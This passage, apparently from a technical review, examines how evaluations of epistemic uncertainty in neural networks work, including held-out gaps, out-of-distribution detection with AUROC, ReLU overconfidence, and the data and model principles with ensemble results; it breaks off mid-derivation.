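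On that split, the ordinary neural linear model and LUNA had nearly the same log-likelihood in the gap (−4.29 and −4.28), although epistemic uncertainty rose by 5 per cent in the neural linear model and 416 per cent in LUNA. LUNA's predictions were less accurate there, which offset the benefit of its wider uncertainty band.

Neither AUROC nor the relative change shows whether the uncertainty is large enough, but the reported errors allow a rough check. If both regions are equally noisy, any rise in mean squared error from the covered inputs to the gap must come from worse predictions, so the epistemic variance should rise by about as much. The figures below for the cement split combine the errors from Thakur and colleagues with Lorsung's averages.

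| Method | Relative change | Rise in squared error | Rise in epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 76% | 2 | 19 |
| Deep ensemble | 121% | 12 | 17 |
| Neural linear model | −6% | 21 | −0.1 |
| LUNA | 56% | 20 | 2.5 |

LUNA's epistemic variance rises, as it should, but by only about an eighth of the amount needed. The Gaussian process appears to overestimate its uncertainty. The errors on covered inputs differ considerably between the ten divisions, so small differences in this table mean little, but the shortfalls of the neural linear model and LUNA are large.

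### A gap that no method detected

Thakur and colleagues removed the middle third of the values for rooms per dwelling from the Boston housing data. All nine methods they tested, including the Gaussian process, gave lower epistemic uncertainty inside the gap than outside it. Lorsung attributes this to the gap being only about 0.5 rooms wide in a range of about 6, and to house values changing steeply with the number of rooms there.

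The gap is narrow because the procedure removes a third of the data points rather than a third of the range. The two are the same if an input variable is evenly spread, but otherwise the gap is narrowest where the data were densest. If the variable is normally distributed, the middle third of the points spans only 0.86 standard deviations, which is about 14 per cent of the range in a sample of 500.

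Other variables can further reduce the effect of the gap. Suppose a typical house differs from its nearest training input by 2 standard deviations across the other variables combined. Moving that training input to the edge of the gap, at most 0.43 standard deviations away in rooms, increases the distance only to √(2² + 0.43²), or about 2.05. The outcome may also depend largely on variables that the training data still cover.

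The prediction errors suggest that little information was missing in the gap. The ensemble's root mean squared error was 2.8 on covered inputs and 3.0 in the gap, and the errors of LUNA and Monte Carlo dropout were slightly lower in the gap. Every method's low epistemic uncertainty there may therefore have been correct, which would make the split a poor test.

A relative change of zero is not a neutral result either, because the gap lies in the middle of the data, while the covered inputs include the extremes, where uncertainty is often high. For example, ordinary linear regression on one evenly spread input, trained on the outer two thirds of a large dataset, is least uncertain at the centre, so its relative change is about −26 per cent. As a control, it would help to train the same method on a random two thirds of the data and compare the two models' uncertainty at the same middle inputs.

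An evaluator can also enlarge the hole by removing data in every direction. Lorsung did this with synthetic data, placing the training inputs at distances between 1 and 2 from the origin. In one dimension, every method except Monte Carlo dropout closely matched a Gaussian process. In three dimensions, only LUNA did, although Lorsung had tuned each method's settings by hand.

### Held-out ages and flow conditions

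Some researchers hold out a range that is meaningful in the application. Thakur and colleagues trained LUNA to estimate age from photographs of actors' faces, leaving out everyone between 30 and 40. Compared with the training data, average epistemic uncertainty was 27 per cent higher for the missing ages and 2 per cent higher for new faces of the covered ages. The gap is in the outcome, age, rather than in an input variable, so the model has to detect unfamiliar ages from the images. The features came from a network already trained on other images, which may have made the missing faces less unfamiliar.

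In engineering, the held-out range can be a set of physical conditions. Simulations of turbulent flow often cannot resolve the smallest eddies, so they approximate the eddies' effects with a formula called a turbulence closure. A neural network can replace this formula, but the simulation may then use the network under conditions outside its training range. Grogan and colleagues tested four methods on this problem, using an existing algebraic closure as the true function. Its two inputs measure how strongly the fluid is stretched and how fast it rotates, and its three outputs are coefficients that determine the turbulent stresses.

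This set-up removes two weaknesses of the UCI tests. The researchers can compute the true output at any input, so they can measure the error everywhere. Because the outputs also contain no noise, all the uncertainty should be epistemic, so log-likelihood comes much closer to testing the epistemic estimate.

Within the training range, the Gaussian process had a root mean squared error of 0.00002, compared with 0.0005 for an ensemble of 40 networks. In the two out-of-training cases, the two methods were similarly accurate, and the ensemble had the best log-likelihood in both. Grogan and colleagues consider ensembles the most practical choice for large closures, partly because the computation needed to train an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points.

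Their cases test extrapolation, whereas a gap split tests interpolation. Training points on both sides of a gap limit how far the plausible functions can spread, so uncertainty should peak near the middle of the gap. Outside the training range, data constrain the functions on only one side, so uncertainty can keep growing until it covers every plausible output. An evaluator who expects a model to be used in more extreme conditions than its training data covers should therefore hold out the ends of the range as well as the middle.

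## Tests with inputs unlike the training data

A gap in one input variable means little for images and text, since a single pixel or word rarely determines the content. Researchers therefore train a model on one dataset and check whether its epistemic uncertainty is higher on inputs from a second dataset than on new inputs from the first. This test, called out-of-distribution detection, is one of the most common and most disputed ways to evaluate epistemic uncertainty.

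### From uncertainty scores to an AUROC

A typical test with images has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks.
2. Compute the epistemic estimate, for example mutual information, for CIFAR-10's test images and for images from another dataset, such as the photographs of house numbers in SVHN.
3. Plot a histogram of the estimates for each dataset and see how far the two overlap.
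4. Compute the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random house number has a higher estimate than a random CIFAR-10 test image.

Suppose the mutual information is 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 bits for three CIFAR-10 images, and 0.10, 0.40 and 0.60 bits for three house numbers. Pairing each house number with each CIFAR-10 image gives nine pairs. The house number at 0.10 has a higher value than two of the CIFAR-10 images, and the other two house numbers have higher values than all three. The AUROC is therefore (2 + 3 + 3)/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair.

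Benchmarks often also report the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs. With only three house numbers, that means catching all of them, so the threshold must lie below 0.10. It then also flags the CIFAR-10 image at 0.30, giving a false-positive rate of one in three.

The procedure works with any score, including measures of total uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the highest class probability of a single network remains highly competitive, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks. This probability reflects total uncertainty, so a high AUROC does not show that a score isolates epistemic uncertainty.

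### Near sets, far sets, corruptions and held-out classes

The result depends heavily on the second dataset.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Example for CIFAR-10 | Do the model's classes include a correct label? |
|---|---|---|
| Far set | House numbers, or random noise | No |
| Near set | CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other classes | No |
| Held-out class | Dogs, when the training data contain only airplanes, cats and trucks | No |
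| Corruptions | CIFAR-10 test images with added noise or blur | Yes |

In the first three rows, no prediction can be right because the true conditional distribution p*(y|x) puts no probability on any of the model's classes. The regret formulas given earlier therefore do not apply in their usual form. Corrupted images, by contrast, keep their labels, so high confidence is reasonable if a network still recognises a blurred cat. Higher uncertainty is desirable only to the extent that the network's predictions get worse.

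Held-out classes can be very hard to detect. Li and colleagues ran the example in the table with ResNet-18, a common image network, and scored each image by the distance of its features from those of the training classes. The AUROC for dogs was 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs. This is a case of feature collapse.

In scientific applications, researchers can sometimes rank the unfamiliar test sets by severity in advance. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied a network that replaces a computationally demanding molecular simulation of fluid flow. It was trained on the swirling flow behind a cylinder. The test sets were, in increasing order of expected severity, the same flow far from the training regions,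 a simple flow between two plates, and random values with no physical meaning. A Gaussian process gave the plate flow higher uncertainty than the random values. The plate flow's simple, distinctive structure put it far from the training data in the network's internal representation.

Ebert and colleagues had also searched for the kernel settings that best separated these datasets, so the Gaussian process's detection scores are weak evidence of how well it would detect shifts that nobody anticipated.

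### Why ReLU classifiers can grow more confident far away

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that standard classifiers can fail even with extremely distant inputs. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Anyone who moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that the line never leaves. From there on, the score of each class changes at a constant rate, and the score with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit. The softmax function turns scores f₁ to f_K into probabilities,

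p_k = exp(f_k) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ)

so the probability of the leading class approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to recalibrate a classifier, only makes the effect appear farther from the training data. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the scores are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training input xₗ. These terms all approach zero far from the data, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues give a bound on the distance needed. With ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 100 in total, every probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 at any input more than 2.7 units from all training inputs.

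*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that an approximate Gaussian distribution over the weights, even those of the last layer alone, prevents this overconfidence. To see why in a two-class case, suppose that, far from the data, the difference between the two scores is wx, where the slope w has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

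| x | Probability of class 1 with w = 0.5 | Probability averaged over w |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.84 |

At large x, almost every sampled network assigns a probability near 1 to one of the classes. However, 16 per cent of the networks have a negative slope and predict class 2, so the average probability of class 1 levels off at 0.84. The entropy of this averaged prediction is 0.63 bits, nearly all of which is mutual information.

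This helps less when the weight distribution is narrow. If the standard deviation of w is 0.1 instead of 0.5, only about one slope in 3.5 million is negative, and the averaged probability is again very close to 1. More training data usually narrows the distribution and so reduces the benefit.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined these results. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe the last-layer Laplace approximation as a remedy that takes little compute for networks that are already trained, but its single Gaussian covers only one region of good weights. In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Pal and Rai (2026) show that a Laplace approximation that also fits the width of the prior to the data can give different uncertainties to two networks that make identical predictions. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights out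 of it by 10 produces such a pair. They therefore convert the network to a standard form, with a fixed balance between incoming and outgoing weights, before fitting the approximation.

Another approach measures the density of the training data in feature space. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on an earlier theorem that this density goes to zero as the input moves away from the origin along almost every straight line, even when a ReLU network computes the features. In the outermost region, the features change at a constant rate, so they eventually leave the area that the training data occupy. The theorem requires the linear functions that produce the features there to be independent of one another.

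All these guarantees concern inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Classifiers are still often highly confident on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using several scores based on the networks' outputs. On average, a score threshold that accepted 95 per cent of ImageNet images also accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

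Developers can train a network to pass the test. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them. This also made the network less confident on unrelated image datasets. Li and colleagues tried a similar method with real photographs as the unfamiliar images. It improved the detection of new classes on most datasets, but accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10 per cent.

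### What the best possible detector measures

The main objection to the test concerns its target. Suppose an evaluator knew the density of the familiar inputs, p_id(x), and that of the unfamiliar inputs, p_ood(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about hypothesis tests, the best possible detector flags an input when

p_ood(x) / p_id(x) > τ

for some threshold τ. No other rule catches more unfamiliar inputs for the same share of false alarms. Paplhám and colleagues point out that neither the labels, the predictor nor the loss appears in this ratio. If researchers relabelled the same photographs for a different task, such as telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones, the best detector would stay the same, while the model's regret could change at every input.

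The ratio can fall with distance from the training data, where uncertainty is expected to rise. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2), which is 7.4 at x = 2 but only 0.000006 at x = −5, although −5 is farther from nearly all the training data. The best detector ranks inputs by x and has an AUROC of 0.92. An epistemic estimate that rises equally in both directions ranks them by |x| and has an AUROC of only 0.86, because it is also high at inputs such as −5, where a model has hardly any data.

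The ratio also stays the same however much training data there is. With 1,000 familiar inputs, about five lie within 0.05 of x = 2. If the labels have a noise variance of 1 and the function is nearly constant over this interval, averaging the labels of those five inputs gives an epistemic variance of about 0.19. With a million familiar inputs, the variance is about 0.00019, but the ratio is still 7.4. Li and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty and membership of another distribution must be different quantities, because unlimited data would eliminate epistemic uncertainty but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

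This shows that the quantities differ, but not that detection must get worse with more data. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the example, the epistemic variance at x = 2 is about 4.5 times that at x = 1 for both sample sizes, so the order stays the same.

Li and colleagues put a Bayesian last layer on fixed image features, trained it on three classes, and found that detection deteriorated towards that of an ordinary network as the training set grew. However, their detection score was the highest class probability, which measures total uncertainty. As the epistemic part shrinks, the aleatoric part increasingly determines that score. The experiment is a good reason to avoid using total uncertainty for detection, but detection with mutual information might have deteriorated less.

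The difference in targets also affects how methods rank. Paplhám and colleagues ranked methods on CIFAR-10H by how well they detected inputs unlike the training data and by how well they identified regret. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 for the near set and 0.04 for the far sets.

### Uncertainty about labels and distance between features

Li and colleagues argue more generally that detectors built from a classifier do not measure what the test is meant to determine, which is whether an input comes from another distribution. A score based on the classifier's outputs measures the model's uncertainty over its labels, and a score based on features measures how unusual the input's internal representation is.

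Scores based on outputs can show too much uncertainty on familiar inputs and too little on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one acceptable label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, the AUROC was around 0.6. The ambiguity in these photographs is aleatoric, so a good epistemic estimate could avoid this mistake. For pictures of striped textures, which are unfamiliar inputs, the scores were no better than chance. Epistemic estimates can also fail here. If a network maps stripes to nearly the same features as a familiar class, a Bayesian last layer will also give them low uncertainty.

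Another problem with feature scores is deciding which features matter. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to select the most useful directions in feature space. This raised the AUROC of a standard feature distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset worked poorly on others. They also trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images by their features, and interpreted its error rate as the minimum for any method that uses those features. For the largest model they tested, the error rate was still above 5 per cent on a difficult dataset similar to the training data. The minimum is not strictly proven, since a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better.

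One of their language examples shows that the test can count justified confidence as a failure. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then tested it on sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. The uncertainty scores almost never flagged these pairs as unfamiliar. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so each pair has a correct answer, which the model may well give. Low epistemic uncertainty would be a failure only where the model's answers were wrong.

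### Detecting a new source without detecting errors

A detector can achieve a high AUROC even if it ignores the classifier's predictions. Suppose its score measures only the distance between an input's features and those of the training data. Replacing the classifier's last layer with random weights would reduce its accuracy on ten classes to about 10 per cent, but the feature distances, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same.

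Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether this matters in practice. They compared deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network, usually from distances or densities in feature space. After training on CIFAR-10, they applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test images, such as noise and motion blur, at five severity levels. They then computed a second AUROC, the probability that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one. They call this calibration, although it checks only the order of the estimates, not their size.

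| Method | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Detecting errors under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a plain network | not reported | not reported | 0.782 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.866 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.850 |
| SNGP: Gaussian process on distance-preserving features | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| DCU: feature density after contrastive training | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.794 |
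| DDU: feature density with distance-preserving features | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.673 |

DCU learns features by telling individual images apart, which is called contrastive training, and then measures how dense the training data are around an input's features. It was the best method at detecting both unfamiliar datasets but hardly better than a plain network at detecting errors. After training on CIFAR-100, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.978 but was slightly worse than the plain network at detecting errors, at 0.750 compared with 0.762. This may be partly because DCU was also the most accurate classifier, so its remaining errors may have been harder to recognise.

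DDU did poorly on both tasks. SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues described earlier, was the only single-network method that consistently beat the plain network at detecting errors. Postels and colleagues note that it was also the only one to derive its uncertainty from the predictive distribution, and that the features the others use contain much information irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct.

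They found a similar pattern with images from a driving simulator, where networks classified every pixel. The training images showed midday scenes, and the test images became gradually darker and rainier. A deep ensemble detected misclassified pixels with an AUROC of 0.863, the plain network with 0.854, and DDU with 0.467, which is slightly worse than chance.

These error scores do not isolate epistemic uncertainty either. Blurring an image removes information, which makes the label harder for any model to determine, so some of the additional errors are aleatoric. But unlike the detection scores, the error scores depend on the predictor.

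### The practical case for the test

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz split the density of a labelled example into p(y|x), which they associate with aleatoric uncertainty, and p(x), which they associate with epistemic uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty means that an input is atypical, detecting atypical inputs is a natural way to evaluate it. Even then, the best detector depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie as well as on p(x). Li and colleagues found that making a density model fit the familiar features less closely could steadily improve detection.

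A warning that an input comes from an unfamiliar source can be useful whether or not it is called epistemic uncertainty. Liu and colleagues describe a chatbot for weather questions. Its users may type anything, so it should decline requests about other subjects instead of treating them as questions about the weather. The test directly measures how well a model detects such requests. In the flow simulations of Ebert and colleagues, the program could return to the slow, reliable simulation whenever the network's input looked unfamiliar.

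The value of such a warning depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, which AUROC does not reflect. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe a common rule that sets the threshold to reject 5 per cent of familiar validation inputs. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are unfamiliar and the rule flags 90 of them. It also flags about 495 familiar requests, so only 15 per cent of its warnings are correct. *Epistemic Deep Learning* therefore also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for the share of correct warnings.

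Liu and colleagues also defend sensitivity to distance as a necessary condition for good uncertainty, which a model fails if it is as certain about house numbers as about cats. Passing shows little beyond meeting this minimum. As explained earlier, however, their argument supports requiring only high total uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. If every member of an ensemble gives all classes equal probability when shown a house number, the ensemble fails the epistemic version of the test but still gives the user an appropriate warning. An evaluator should therefore examine total uncertainty before rejecting a model for a low epistemic AUROC.

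A pass is more informative if the evaluator also computes the same AUROC for a feature distance that ignores the classifier's predictions. If this distance does as well as the epistemic estimate, the test gives no reason to think that the estimate reflects the predictor's epistemic uncertainty.

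## Tests that change the training set, the model or the label noise

An evaluator can also test an epistemic estimate by retraining the model under different conditions and comparing the estimates on the same test inputs. More training data should lower epistemic uncertainty, while noisier labels should mainly raise the aleatoric estimate. Some researchers also expect larger models to have higher epistemic uncertainty, but this is harder to justify.

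### Training on growing subsets

The data test goes back to Kendall and Gal, who trained networks with Monte Carlo dropout on a quarter, a half and all of two small image datasets, Make3D and CamVid. The Make3D networks estimated the distance to every pixel, and the CamVid networks assigned every pixel of a street scene to one of 11 classes. Kendall and Gal also ran the networks on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. The table gives the average uncertainty estimates, with the epistemic values for CamVid in thousandths.

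| Training data | Test data | Estimate | Quarter | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D | Make3D | Epistemic | 7.73 | 4.38 | 2.78 |
| Make3D | Make3D | Aleatoric | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.485 |
| Make3D | NYUv2 | Epistemic | 15.0 | not reported | 4.87 |
| CamVid | CamVid | Epistemic | 1.96 | 1.66 | 1.36 |
| CamVid | CamVid | Aleatoric | 0.106 | 0.156 | 0.111 |
| CamVid | NYUv2 | Epistemic | 10.9 | not reported | 11.8 |

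On test images from the same dataset, the epistemic estimate fell by 64 per cent for Make3D and 31 per cent for CamVid. The aleatoric estimate hardly changed for Make3D. For CamVid it rose by almost half and then fell back, so the aleatoric estimate can change that much without any change in the noise.

The NYUv2 results are less clear. The CamVid networks became slightly less certain about indoor scenes as they saw more streets, which fits the view that extra data from one source give little information about another. For the Make3D networks, the estimate on NYUv2 fell by 68 per cent, a little more than on Make3D, although none of the added images came from NYUv2. An estimate that shrinks by the same factor everywhere passes the data test even though the shrinkage does not depend on where the data are. Such uniform shrinkage is correct for a straight line through the origin, as an earlier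 example showed, but would be surprising for images.

Checking the direction of the change also doesn't test its size. The root mean squared error on Make3D fell from 5.76 to 3.87, so the mean squared error fell by about 18. If the variances are in the same units as the squared error, the epistemic variance fell by only 5.

### Two principles

In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) argue that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends too much on the prior for any single number to be right. They propose two qualitative principles instead.

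- The data principle: if one training set contains another, epistemic uncertainty after training on the larger set is no higher at any input.
- The model principle: if one model contains another, epistemic uncertainty is no lower in the larger model at any input. A model contains another if freezing some of its parameters at fixed values produces the smaller one, with the same prior on the remaining parameters.

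The argument for the data principle comes from active learning. Suppose a system does not buy a label because the model's epistemic uncertainty about that input is below a threshold. It would be odd for the same system to buy the label after the model has learned from more data. The reason for the model principle is that a larger model can represent more functions that fit the same data.

Bayesian linear regression satisfies both. With k uncorrelated regressors of unit variance, prior variance σ₀² for each coefficient, noise variance σ² and n observations, the average epistemic variance is

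k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

If both variances are 1, ten regressors and 99 observations give 0.10. Adding 100 observations reduces this to 0.05, whereas adding ten regressors instead raises it to 0.20.

### Why mutual information falls on average

For other models, Fellaji and colleagues prove a weaker form of the data principle. Let Y be the unknown label at a test input, Y′ the label of a new training example and Θ the model's parameters. Writing each mutual information as a difference of entropies and rearranging the terms gives

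I(Y; Θ) − I(Y; Θ | Y′) = I(Y; Y′) − I(Y; Y′ | Θ)

The left-hand side is the expected fall in epistemic uncertainty from observing Y′. The last term on the right is zero because labels are independent given the parameters. The expected fall is therefore I(Y; Y′), the information that the new label provides about the test label. It cannot be negative, and it is zero if the new example is irrelevant to the test input.

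A single surprising observation can still raise mutual information. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and a model assigns a 95 per cent probability to the first value. The mutual information is 0.12 bits. If the next toss is heads, it falls to 0.01 bits. If the toss is tails, the probability assigned to the first value drops to 68 per cent, and mutual information rises to 0.47 bits. The model's predicted probability of heads is 86 per cent, so the expected mutual information after one toss is 0.08 bits, which is lower than before, as the theorem requires.

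This average uses the model's own probabilities for the next label. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.1, the toss usually lands tails, and the average after one toss is 0.43 bits. A model with exact inference but a mistaken prior can therefore become more uncertain with more data, and it should, because the data are evidence against its prior. Its uncertainty falls again with further tosses.

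A rise in epistemic uncertainty at one input or after one new example is therefore not evidence of a fault. The exception is Gaussian process regression with a fixed kernel and known noise, where the epistemic variance does not depend on the outcomes.

### Results for ensembles, dropout and evidential networks

To test both principles, Fellaji and colleagues trained fully connected networks on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, the inputs were features from a network already trained on other images. They varied the amount of training data from 0.5 to 100 per cent, with each subset containing all the smaller ones. They also varied the size of the two hidden layers, from 128 and 64 units in the smallest network to 2,048 and 1,024 in the largest.

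They averaged mutual information over the test set and counted how often the average changed in the right direction from one training-set size or network size to the next. The percentages are consistent with a grid of 13 training-set sizes and 5 network sizes, which has 60 steps for the data principle and 52 for the model principle.

| Method | Data: MNIST | Data: SVHN | Data: CIFAR-10 | Model: MNIST | Model: SVHN | Model: CIFAR-10 |
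|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidential network | 92% | 88% | 92% | 6% | 15% | 6% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% | 0% | 17% | 15% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% |

Every established method violated the model principle at most steps. The data principle held much better, except on CIFAR-10, where the deep ensemble and dropout with label smoothing both scored below the 50 per cent expected from an estimate that moved up and down at random. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give some probability to every class, made dropout comply less often. It pulls all predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes, which reduces the disagreement between them.

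In these percentages, an increase of 0.1 per cent counts as one violation, the same as a doubling, so a method whose estimate has levelled off can fail many steps because of small random changes.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. Average epistemic uncertainty on the test images should fall as training data is added, but it did so only from about 1,000 training images upwards. Below 1,000, it rose with more data. With large training sets, the ensemble also had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty for images it misclassified than for those it classified correctly. With small training sets, the estimates for the two groups were similar, so they were of little use when training data was scarcest.

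This is probably because networks trained on very little data all make similar, nearly even predictions, so their mutual information is close to zero, as with ensemble A earlier.

A poor approximation of the posterior is a likely cause of the violations when a method fails as often as the deep ensemble did on CIFAR-10. Fellaji and colleagues conclude that it is the only possible cause, since exact mutual information must fall in expectation, but a mistaken prior could also produce a rise, even with exact inference. The theorem's average is over the new training labels that the model expects, whereas the experiment used one particular set of added labels and averaged over test images.

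The length of training may also matter. In their experiments with fully connected networks, Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, 100 for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. With the same batch size, a subset a hundredth as large receives about a hundredth as many weight updates. Networks trained on few images could therefore agree partly because training stopped before their predictions had moved far from their initial, nearly even values.

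### An ensemble designed to pass

The conflictual ensemble in the table is Fellaji and colleagues' own method. It trains one network per class, using a loss that slightly favours that class, as if one invented example of the class were added for every 20 real examples. With little data, this makes the networks disagree. On CIFAR-10, the method also had a better average Brier loss than the ordinary deep ensemble (0.528 compared with 0.589) and was better at detecting unfamiliar images. On SVHN, it was worse at detecting its own errors, with an average AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.83.

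However, the number of invented examples grows with the number of real ones, so the disagreement never disappears. For an image that certainly belongs to class 1, the network that favours class 1 gives that class a probability of 1 with unlimited data. Each of the others gives it 1/1.05, or about 0.95, and assigns the rest to its own favoured class. With ten classes, the mutual information of this ensemble is about 0.14 bits, although there is nothing left to learn. An estimate can thus fall each time data are added and still approach the wrong value. The data principle therefore also needs the requirement, included in Bengs and colleagues' list, that epistemic uncertainty approach zero as data accumulate.

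### Epistemic collapse in wide networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, repeated the model-size experiment on MNIST with ensembles of ten networks. The networks ranged from hidden layers of 64 and 32 units to layers 128 times as wide. The unfamiliar data were clothing images from Fashion-MNIST.

| Width | Mutual information, MNIST | Mutual information, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | AUROC for detecting Fashion-MNIST |
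|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 98.0% | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 98.6% | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 98.7% | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 98.5% | 0.848 |

Mutual information fell by 76 per cent on the digits and by about half on the clothing between the narrowest and widest networks. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. Detection of unfamiliar images, measured by AUROC, could improve slightly even though the estimates shrank, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images. An evaluator who reports only AUROC would miss the collapse, which matters to anyone who compares the estimate with a fixed threshold.

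The consequences can be worse on harder data such as CIFAR-10. Fellaji and Pennerath trained fully connected networks on it and found that large networks with few training images were on average less uncertain about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images, which put the AUROC below 0.5. They had no explanation for why the same happened with small networks trained on many images.

Kirsch's proposed explanation starts from ensembles of ensembles. Suppose that an evaluator divides many networks into groups, averages the predictions within each group and measures the disagreement between the groups. As the groups grow, the law of large numbers brings all their averages close to the same value, so the disagreement between groups approaches zero. By the chain rule for mutual information,

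disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

To demonstrate this, he trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups of equal size, from 24 groups of one network to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them shrank and the detection of house numbers slowly got worse. He found the same collapse in a regression on four data points and in ensembles of random forests, so it does not depend on how neural networks learn.

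The effect can also be large when variance is the measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the 24 predictions vary independently with variance v, the formula that divides by the number of members gives about 0.96v for 24 single networks and about 0.04v for two groups of 12. The overall average prediction is the same in both cases, so the total uncertainty is too. The aleatoric estimate rises by as much as the epistemic estimate falls, and no score on test labels can detect the difference.

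A lower value is right as an estimate of the randomness of training, because an average of 12 networks varies less between training runs than a single network does. Its variance is v/12, or about 0.08v. The formula gives half of this, 0.04v, because it divides by the number of groups (two) instead of by one less. But averaging networks adds no information about the true outcome probabilities and doesn't remove errors that all the networks share, so a lower value is wrong as an estimate of uncertainty about those probabilities.

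Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average internally over many similar parts, so that an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. To look for such parts, he searched a single wide MNIST network for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified the training digits well. These subnetworks disagreed with each other almost as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble of the same width. This shows that one network can contain several distinct classifiers, but it is weaker evidence that averaging over them caused the collapse, because the search rewarded subsets for being different. Kirsch says the finding is consistent with his hypothesis but does not prove it.

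### Is the model principle sound?

The failures of the established methods are evidence against them only if the model principle is correct. The proof for linear regression assumes that the noise level is known. If a model also has to learn the noise level, adding a parameter can correctly make it less uncertain.

Suppose 100 observations follow the line y = 10x with noise variance 0.01, and x is evenly spread between −1 and 1. In a model with only an intercept, the variation due to the slope counts as noise. The estimated noise variance is therefore about 33, and the epistemic variance of the mean is about 33/100, or 0.33. Adding a slope reduces the estimated noise variance to about 0.01 and the average epistemic variance to about 2 × 0.01/100, or 0.0002. The larger model contains the smaller one, and both calculations are close to exact Bayesian inference with a broad prior.

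Fellaji and colleagues acknowledge that, for mutual information, the principle holds only on average. The larger model's mutual information is at least the average over all the smaller models obtained by freezing the extra parameters, weighted by how plausible each frozen value is given the data. In the example, a slope of zero has almost no weight, so the result is consistent with the theorem. They add that this average helps little when comparing two particular models.

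The number of parameters in a neural network is also a poor measure of how many functions training can produce. Gradient descent tends to pick similar functions from the many that fit the data, even without an explicit penalty. If this tendency, called implicit regularisation, is stronger in wider networks, they can agree more despite having more parameters. The larger networks in Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments were also somewhat more accurate, so part of the fall in their epistemic uncertainty may have been justified.

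Kirsch relates the agreement to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training follows a fixed kernel. He writes that all random starts then lead to the same function, but this needs a qualification. For regression with squared loss, the trained function is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

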